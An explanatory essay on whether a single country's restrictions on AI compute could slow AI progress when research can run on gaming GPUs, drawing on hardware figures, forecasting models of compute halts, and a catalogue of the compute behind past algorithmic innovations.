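# Can one country slow AI development when research runs on gaming GPUs?

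## What a national slowdown would restrict and what a gaming GPU is

A unilateral slowdown is a restriction one country places on its own AI development without a matching commitment from its rivals. Most proposals for slowing AI would limit compute, the computing power used by developers, because the most capable systems need buildings full of specialised chips. Yet a lot of AI software also runs on gaming GPUs, the graphics cards sold for playing video games. A government can inspect the buildings at home, but it has much less control over the cards and none over buildings abroad, so the delay from a national restriction is hard to estimate.

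Suppose the US Congress banned training runs above a certain size. A US restriction would cover more hardware than any other country's, because 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Chinese companies would continue training large models, and American shops would still sell Nvidia's RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card. A researcher whose employer had cancelled its next big model could still use two of these cards at home to run models that other people have released. She could probably also test an idea on a small model and post the result online, where a laboratory in Beijing would read it. It is much more doubtful that she could train a competitor to the best models in the world.

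*Building the Pause Button*, a plan by the campaign group PauseAI for an international ban on superintelligent AI, assumes that no country will pause on its own. Its reasoning is that a country keeps the benefits of moving fast, while the harm from neglecting safety falls on everyone.

### Training, inference and experiments

Training is the computation that produces a model. Software feeds the model data, measures its errors, adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and repeats this many times. Every chip in the run works on the same set of parameters, so the chips have to exchange results constantly. A frontier run, which aims at the highest capability of its day, is therefore a single enormous job. PauseAI puts the hardware behind GPT-4, now an old OpenAI model, at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips costing $10,000 each, or about $250 million.

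Inference means running a model after training has finished. Each copy of a model answers requests on one chip or a handful of them, and separate copies don't need to communicate. One person can run a small model on a single graphics card. A company with millions of users needs many chips, but they can be in different cities.

To find better methods, researchers typically train a model much smaller than the one they eventually want, once with a new idea and once without, and compare the results. Each run can be small, but together these experiments use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at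 other laboratories.

We can infer little from that 90% about whether the experiments were small enough for gaming GPUs. Ten thousand small runs could in principle move to home computers, but a few dozen large test runs for a final training run could not.

### One gaming card against one data-centre chip

AI hardware is usually compared with the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Faster chips have since replaced it at the frontier, so the comparison below makes the gaming card look slightly better than a comparison with current chips would. The technical figures come from the manufacturer.

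| | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM version) | Ratio, H100 to RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, with sparsity | 419 teraFLOP/s | 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 4.7 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 1.9 |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 900 GB/s (NVLink) | 7 |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | 1.2 |
| Price in late 2026 | from $6,599 | about $31,000 | 4.7 |

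A teraFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern. Without it, both speeds halve (NVIDIA gives 209.5 teraFLOP/s for the gaming card) and their ratio stays the same. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises a much larger figure, 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, but this counts arithmetic on four-bit numbers. Those suit running compressed models, while most training uses longer numbers.

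In raw arithmetic, then, five gaming cards beat one H100. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has reached the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, and matching 1% of that would take about 940,000 RTX 5090s. Those cards would draw nearly four times as much electricity as the H100s they replaced, so a warehouse of them would be easier to spot than a data centre with the same computing power. Gaming cards escape notice only while they are spread across many places.

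The RTX 5090 has lost its price advantage over the H100. It launched in January 2025 at $1,999, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*, and at that price it offered roughly three times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 does today. By 15 November 2026, the cheapest one at the retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, puts a new H100 at about $31,000. At these prices, each chip costs about $31 per teraFLOP/s without sparsity. The RTX 5090's advantage could return, since its current price reflects scarcity, and people who bought early already have their cards.

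A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can train or run. The standard training method takes about 16 bytes for every parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the gradient (the direction in which to change it), and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that guide the adjustments. An RTX 5090 can hold all this for a model of at most 2 billion parameters, and an H100 for one of 5 billion. A model of 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, which means 14 H100s or 35 gaming cards, not counting the memory needed for the data. Inference, or running a trained model, needs only the parameters, and users can compress each to half a byte with some loss of quality. So a card that can train a 2-billion-parameter model by the standard method can run one of 30 billion and still have memory left over. Engineers can reduce the memory needed for training, generally by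 making it slower, but training still needs more than inference.

When a model is spread over many chips, the speed of the links between them matters. In one standard arrangement, groups of chips process different data, then combine their gradients before the next step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one set of gradients is 140 gigabytes. NVIDIA rates the H100's NVLink connection at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, so a one-way copy takes about a third of a second. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink. Over PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer, the same copy takes a little over two seconds, and over a home internet line that uploads 100 megabits per second, it takes three hours. A training run has many thousands of steps, so whether home computers can train anything large depends mostly on how far researchers can reduce the data sent between them.

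### Why compute became the target

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable because big training runs need physical sites that consume a lot of power. It is excludable because a government can deny people advanced chips through licences and export controls. It is also quantifiable, so the EU can attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations.

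AI chips are also easier for a regulator to trace because so few companies are involved in making them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Zeiss, a German company, makes the optics for those machines. According to PauseAI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90% of modern AI chips.

Gaming cards weaken most of these controls. A card at full load draws less power than a small electric heater, and it draws much the same whether its owner is training a model or playing a game. Anyone can buy one, and nobody keeps a register of what owners compute. The supply chain is the exception. TSMC also makes the chip in the RTX 5090, so a government with influence over TSMC could cut off new gaming cards too. But that would deny them to every gamer and still wouldn't affect the cards people already own. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account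 of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, predicts that public support for a ban would end once it "starts interfering with their laptops or gaming rigs". That seems right, at least for any threat short of an obvious emergency.

### Pauses, slower paces, caps and building halts

People use "slowdown" for measures that restrict quite different things.

A pause stops frontier training for a period. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly imagined a ban on models that used more training compute than GPT-4, with smaller models still allowed, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. Astral Codex Ten describes versions ranging from an immediate six-month pause, to one saved until just before AI becomes dangerous, to a total stop.

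A slowdown leaves frontier work legal but gives it fewer resources. One proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), gives the example of a company that cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The chips taken off research keep running on other work.

A cap limits the computing operations that go into any one model, with no end date. AI development can continue under a cap in two ways. First, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a capped company could keep most of its research going and even move the spare chips to experiments. Second, better methods let developers build more capable models within the same cap. If an improvement halves the compute that a given capability needs, developers can build a model that used to require twice the limit.

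A halt to new data centres stops a country's stock of hardware from growing but does not restrict how existing hardware is used. The effect starts small and compounds. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI capacity doubles every nine months. If a country's stock would otherwise have grown at that rate, after one year without building it would have about 40% of the compute it could have had. But its companies might rent the difference abroad. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected laboratories in pausing countries to do this.

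These differences change how much gaming GPUs matter. Under a pause or a cap, researchers can keep experimenting in data centres and have little reason to use gaming GPUs at home. Those GPUs become important when a government also restricts experiment compute, as Dean and Larsen's reallocation would. That policy is stricter and would probably have more effect on the discovery of new methods, but home hardware could make it less effective.

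### What would count as effective

The easiest effect for a country to achieve is a delay in its own AI development. If its best models in 2029 are the ones it would otherwise have had in 2028, the policy has delayed its AI by a year.

Delaying the world frontier is harder. If the country leads its nearest rival by six months and stops completely for a year, a rival that keeps its old speed draws level after six months and then moves ahead. The world's best model is then six months later than it would have been, and the second half of the halt adds no further delay. In this simple picture, the delay can't exceed the country's lead. The delay could be larger if the rival was advancing partly by copying the leader, because it now has nothing new to copy. Epoch AI points out that when most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can repeat it for a fraction of the cost.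 The delay could be smaller if the rival sees the halt as an opportunity and invests more.

Some advocates care less about the date than about what happens before it. They want time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for governments to prepare. By this standard, a six-month delay that researchers use well could be worth more than two unused years. But alignment researchers benefit from studying advanced models, which a very strict halt may prevent. Another worry, which Astral Codex Ten calls compute overhang, is that hardware keeps improving during a pause, so companies jump ahead all at once when it ends, with less opportunity to find faults along the way.

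### Three claims about gaming GPUs

"You can do AI research on gaming GPUs" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Running AI research on a gaming GPU can mean running finished models. Nvidia sells the RTX 5090 partly for this purpose. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough for a personal computer trailed the frontier by less than a year. A national slowdown won't take these models away from people who have already downloaded them. However, somebody with a large cluster usually trained them or trained the stronger model they learned from.

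Saying that research runs on gaming GPUs can mean that people can discover better methods on them. This meaning is the disputed one. It depends on whether an idea that works on a small model also works on a large one, and on how often researchers need a large run to find out. A method is only information, so a discovery on a home computer in the restricted country can improve a model in a rival's data centre within weeks.

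It can also mean that gaming GPUs can train a frontier model. The memory and link figures above are strong evidence that no single household could do this. It is still unclear whether thousands of owners could pool their cards over the internet, and how large a model they could train before the traffic between the cards cancelled the gain from pooling them.

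## Estimates from theory of the hardware AI needs and the delay a halt would bring

A government that watches only data centres will miss any AI that fits on a gaming GPU, so it matters how much hardware a very capable AI would need. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

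Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, counts a system as "human-level" only if it can invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. But he also assumes people have known how to build such a system for about three years, so engineers have had time to make it efficient.

### From the brain to a graphics card

Byrnes reasons that the brain already does everything human-level intelligence requires, so a well-designed program would need no more computation than the brain does. He starts with figures from a report by Joe Carlsmith. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes uses 1 because, on one plausible account, a synapse contributes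 to little more than simple logic (ANDs and ORs). This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an RTX 4090.

Byrnes considers even this estimate too high. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Simulating neurons would be wasteful in the same way. For a program that used the brain's methods without imitating its cells, Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps another 100, though he admits he has no justification for that number.

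The card also has to hold what the AI knows. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. The kind of knowledge that language models have seems to take up roughly a tenth of the cortex, and he thinks it would compress to about a gigabyte, so he scaled that up to get the total. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

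In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. He left his odds unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of that size. That seems a bit too relaxed, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. If the true figure is near 100, the AI's knowledge won't fit on the card and the program would have to keep fetching it from somewhere slower.

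Readers of Byrnes's post objected that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. One reader calculated that a card imitating the brain would spend most of its time multiplying zeros and would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's limit. The reader also thought that memory bandwidth alone would require a hundred RTX 4090s. An engineer who works on inference chips allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, or 68 terabytes, and estimated that this would require 960 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips, costing $24 million.

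Byrnes replied that these calculations are for copying the brain connection by connection, which no programmer would have to do. About a hundred neurons in the cortex form a unit called a minicolumn. Someone who knew what a minicolumn computes could program that directly, without simulating its neurons one by one.

He also compared the brain with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses ten times as much. The comparison gives little support to the objection's suggestion that the brain's huge number of synapses reduces the computation it needs.

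Nobody can settle how much hardware AI needs without knowing the algorithm, but the gap between the two sides matters less for policy than it seems to. About 100 H100s provide 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and 960 A100s are 4% of the number PauseAI gives for training GPT-4. The critics' machine would be too big for a bedroom, but thousands of companies and universities could afford one.

### Running an AI, training it and finding out how

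All these figures are for running an AI that somebody has already invented and trained. Byrnes thinks that important ideas are still missing, and his calculation can't be used to predict when anyone will find them. He expects that the discovery could happen on modest hardware, because people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on huge ones. A startup or university group might therefore be the first to find a much more efficient kind of algorithm. This is a reasonable guess, but the brain isn't evidence for it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the brain's design, and an estimate of what it takes to run one brain leaves out that search.

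Byrnes describes two estimates of how much computation training takes compared with a year of work afterward, and they differ by a factor of about ten million. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million.

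Whether gaming GPUs could train such a system depends on this difference. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, twenty years of brain activity is about 6 × 10²² FLOP. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would take 24 years to do that much computation, and 300 of them would take a month if they could share the work efficiently. With a ratio of 300 million, training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. All the AI chips in the world, which Epoch AI puts at 20 million H100-equivalents, would take a year and a half to do that.

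Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap, and he doubts that it matters much for governance. Even if only a few closely monitored companies could train a human-level AI, he expects that its parameters would eventually leak and that people could then fine-tune it (change its behaviour with a little extra training) for dangerous purposes at low cost.

He may be right about a world in which the AI already exists. But a slowdown aims to postpone that world, and one of his readers pointed out that this depends on how much computing power training takes. If the ratio is 20, a ban on large data centres would barely delay anyone who had the right idea. If it is several hundred million, there is nothing to leak until somebody completes an enormous training run, which a ban could prevent.

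### Stopping growth in 2027 or in 2029

The brain argument contains no dates, so estimating a delay requires a model of how quickly researchers improve their methods and how much hardware they use to do it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built one and described it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer.

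Capability in this model depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Efficiency rises with research effort, which comes from experiment compute, human staff and AI systems that take over part of the work. Each improvement takes more effort than the last.

The forecasters convert effective compute into a date using a trend measured by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is how long a human would take to do a software task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would have and extend the trend until it reaches that length. They say that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

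In a 2026 discussion on the LessWrong forum about a proposed US moratorium on new data centres, a participant ran the model with no growth in compute. The participant was evidently one of the model's developers, since they wrote of "our website" and used an unreleased version. The run used the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. In the last column, superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

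| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Wait after the halt | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | – | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | about 12 years | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years | 4 years |

A halt in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by about nine years, while a halt in 2029 delays it by about one year. In both cases, developers keep all their existing chips for training and experiments but get no more.

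### Why a halt works slowly

The developer explained the result with a simplified formula. With the numbers put in, it comes to roughly this:

research effort = (experiment compute)^0.4 × (labour)^0.24

The first exponent comes from the team's estimate, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. For labour, the team estimated that a hundred times as many coders would only double the effort. The developer raised this to a factor of three to allow for researchers who do other work.

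Experiment compute was tripling every year at the time, and the team expected this to slow to a doubling by 2030. Human labour was doubling every year, and they expected its growth to slow to 1.5 times a year. Under the formula, the extra compute raises research effort by 30% to 55% a year and the extra staff raise it by 10% to 20%. The developer took values near the middle, 40% and 15%. Because these gains multiply, their logarithms add, and log 1.4 is about 70% of the sum of log 1.4 and log 1.15. Compute therefore provides about 70% of the growth in research effort.

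A halt takes effect gradually because a laboratory loses only the chips it would have added later. Its research effort grows by 15% a year instead of about 61% (1.4 × 1.15). After one year, its effort is 71% of what it would have been, after two years 51%, and after three years 36%. At first, progress falls less steeply than effort because a laboratory that has moved more slowly still has easier improvements left to make.

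Software progress eventually slows to about 30% of its old rate, but the developer judged that it would average about half the old rate over the first twelve years. In the calculation, growth in training compute accounted for roughly half of all progress, and that growth has stopped. With software supplying the other half at half speed, overall progress falls to about a quarter of its former pace, so a three-year wait becomes twelve years.

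A halt in 2029 comes too late for most of this to happen. By then, two more years of growth at these rates have given developers four to nine times as many chips for experiments. They are only 1.2 years from the Automated Coder, and they reach it before the missing chips make much difference. The later stage still lengthens from 1.3 years to four, because coding labour is then plentiful and experiment compute is scarce.

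The delay therefore depends on how close the milestone is when the halt begins, and the forecasters now expect it sooner. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On that schedule, a halt in January 2027 would begin about eighteen months before the milestone. That timing is much more like the table's 2029 case than its 2027 case, so the delay would probably be closer to one year than to nine.

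### How much rests on the survey number

The least certain input is the factor of 2.5, because it comes from researchers' predictions. If ten times the compute gave only 1.5 times the effort, compute would still supply about half of the growth in research effort, and if it gave five times the effort, about 80%. So it's fairly safe to say that a halt would slow software progress substantially, but the date 2039 is much less certain.

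The same formula gives a rough estimate for a stricter policy that closes data centres to AI experiments and leaves researchers with gaming GPUs. If they had a tenth of their former experiment compute, research effort would immediately drop by a factor of 2.5. With a hundredth, the factor would be about six. Discovery would slow considerably but would be far from stopping.

This applies the formula to changes far larger than the modest ones it was built for. The formula also treats compute as a single quantity, so it doesn't distinguish many small experiments from one large one. It therefore understates the ban's effect if the important discoveries need large runs, and overstates it if small runs are enough.

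### A model with more dependence on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from simpler premises and find that progress depends even more on compute. They use two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon (the length of task that an AI can handle), C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. λ measures how much more experiments speed this up, and β measures how much past improvements make the next one harder to find.

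Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, everything on the right-hand side of the first equation depends on one growth rate. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so the three researchers infer that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

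Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Because the relation is linear, stopping compute growth completely would reduce it by about 90%, leaving progress at about a tenth of its old speed, compared with a quarter in the AI Futures run. But the tenth is a long-run figure, and progress would take longer to fall that far after a complete stop than after the gradual slowdowns they had in mind.

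The researchers looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in which the developers used the same methods at several sizes. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. The researchers don't regard this evidence as decisive, and it tests only the first equation. They assume that better algorithms require experiment compute, which somebody with a gaming GPU and a good idea would dispute.

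The model still shows that a mild slowdown in compute growth could delay AI by years. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028 without any government restrictions. The date when AI can do tasks that take a person a month then moves from 2029, on the simple trend, to 2033. The delay is seven years if AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time.

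### Whether AI researchers could replace the missing chips

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The model rules this out by assumption, because labour doesn't limit research in its equations. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a country's research workforce could multiply even if its hardware were frozen.

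Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. A standard formula for research effort is:

effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed K. When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that depends on K, however much labour is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of powers, as in the developer's simplified version above, and adding labour always helps, but by less and less.

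Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as firms do when they can easily substitute one input for the other.

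A second version of the estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because bigger frontier models need bigger test runs. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. With this change, the estimate for σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

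So data from the same companies and years lead to opposite answers, depending on whether research needs compute in general or experiments near the size of the latest model, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By Epoch AI's figures, about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which suggests how uncertain any such ratio is.

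Their second version includes a number, x, for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000 and the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ, but its size determines whether a researcher at home can fit a useful experiment on her GPU.

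People who do this work mostly expect compute to remain a constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, providing 900 times the labour. Five people is a small sample, and nobody has worked in such a laboratory.

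Forecasters have built similar views into their models. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour can multiply research effort by at most 15. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the middle case, in which σ is 1. Its author built it in about 15 hours, so its agreement with other forecasts shouldn't count for much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of training compute could hold back capabilities. A laboratory with many AI researchers might find a better method and still lack the chips to train a large model with it.

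AI already does enough research for this to matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. OpenAI reported the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

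This acceleration makes a slowdown less effective because labour now contributes more of the growth in research effort than the 30% in the developer's calculation, and because milestones are closer, so a halt has less time to work. But both companies kept adding chips while their research sped up, so the acceleration doesn't show that AI labour can replace chips.

AI labour also needs chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. After a halt, a laboratory has to divide a fixed stock of chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. A government could reduce the stock further, but it would have trouble stopping people from running AI researchers on gaming GPUs if good enough models were available to download.

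### The rival that the model leaves out

The AI Futures run stops compute growth for the leading developers and does not model a rival that continues. Its date of 2039 therefore assumes that nobody else takes the lead in the meantime, as might happen under an international agreement. For one country acting alone, the date at best estimates the delay to that country's own AI. A rival that was a year behind and kept its normal pace would reach the Automated Coder around 2031, whatever the halted country did.

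The rival might not keep its normal pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restrictions would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train their own on (distillation) and worse algorithms to steal. The mathematical model has no term for either effect, so it can't be used to estimate whether China would lose a few months or several years.

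## How much computing power past discoveries used

In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, and training took five to six days. AlexNet did so well that much of the field switched to neural networks, which AI still uses. The researchers wrote that memory and training time limited the size of their network, and they expected faster GPUs to improve their results.

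AlexNet is one famous case, from a time when hardly anyone had large computers for AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two modern language models and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each one.

### How Barnett counted

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started with two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both developers published detailed accounts of the training. He read these, along with the accounts of three earlier models that the two built on, and listed the methods used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The list excludes ideas that neither company adopted, even much-cited ones.

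He then read the paper that introduced each method. If the inventors trained twelve models to test their idea, he added up the estimated operations for all twelve, including versions that left out one component to see whether it mattered. He also worked out the combined speed of the chips they used. Some papers didn't give enough detail, and he got a few figures directly from the researchers.

He needed both numbers because some methods take very few operations but a lot of hardware. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine compute the same result more efficiently, so researchers can test them with a few passes through a model, without a full training run. But seven of the nine still used hardware with combined speeds of 5,000 to 480,000 teraFLOP/s. PTD-P, a way of dividing a large model among many chips, ran on the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

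### What strict caps would have allowed

Barnett next asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. A cap could limit the operations each researcher or company may run, say to 10²¹ FLOP a month, or the hardware they may own. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under either a budget equal to the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s.

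He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he expects the same of American export controls on AI chips. This finding is inconvenient for him because he thinks giving up some speed in AI for safety is probably worth it. He suggests combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

Eight H100s do arithmetic about as fast as 38 RTX 5090s, and either set costs roughly $250,000. Few people would keep that much hardware at home, but a small company or a university department could afford it.

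The result for the hardware limit is weaker than it looks, because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, 13 of which stayed under the limit of eight H100s. Of the 13 innovations without figures, nine used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP each, enough to keep eight H100s busy for at least six months at half their rated speed. Their developers probably had many more than eight chips. If those nine exceeded the limit and the other four did not, the limit would have allowed 17 of the 36 innovations, a little under half.

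A cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2 would also become less restrictive as methods improve. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, estimated that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By January 2026 he could train a slightly better model for about $73, according to a note quoted in Willison (2026). The drop came partly from cheaper computing and partly from better methods.

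### The same experiments on one gaming card

Barnett puts the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, by the figure Byrnes used for his brain comparison, so a home computer with one would need about 480,000 seconds, or six days, to do the same amount of computation.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | One RTX 4090, full speed | Half speed |
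|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into pieces of words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 30 hours | 2.5 days |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days | 11 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 months | 6 months |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Saves memory when a model runs | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 9 months | 18 months |
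| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Saves more of that memory | 1.6 × 10²³ | 60 years | 120 years |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | 150 years | 290 years |

The inventors of the Transformer, the most influential idea in the catalogue, used a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Its combined speed was 85 teraFLOP/s, almost exactly that of a single RTX 4090 gaming GPU.

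No card runs at full speed for long, though, and half the rated speed is a good result even for data-centre chips. In the first run on nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how fast Karpathy's small open-source project can match GPT-2, eight H100s did 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in about three hours, which is half their rated speed. The last column of the table assumes the gaming card also runs at half its rated speed. This may be slightly unfair to the card, because the 8.3 × 10¹³ figure leaves out its faster units for multiplying matrices.

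At half its peak speed, an RTX 4090 performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Ten of the 36 innovations Barnett studied used no more than that, leaving out the methods for spreading work over many chips, which nobody can test on one card.

Memory is a separate obstacle. An RTX 4090 can train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters with the standard method. If the model fits but the data for one training step does not, the program can process the data in smaller portions and add up the results before adjusting the parameters. Karpathy's code does this even on H100s when they run out of memory. If the model doesn't fit, researchers need a different method or card.

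*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) shows how researchers work around these limits. The researchers did everything on one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU whose memory limited almost every choice they made. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters to design small image-recognition networks, then trained and tested those networks on the same card. To fit the language model in memory, they compressed its parameters to half a byte each and trained only a small set of added ones, with one example at a time. Each image network got one pass through the data and at most eight minutes. The language model and the image networks took turns on the card because testing several networks in parallel caused memory conflicts.

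### Failed experiments, large tests and economies

Barnett's totals come from published experiments and leave out failed attempts, so he calls them a lower bound on the compute that researchers actually used. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible, gives some idea of how much can be missing. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory). They reduced the number of training steps from the human result of 2,990 to 2,930, an improvement of 2%.

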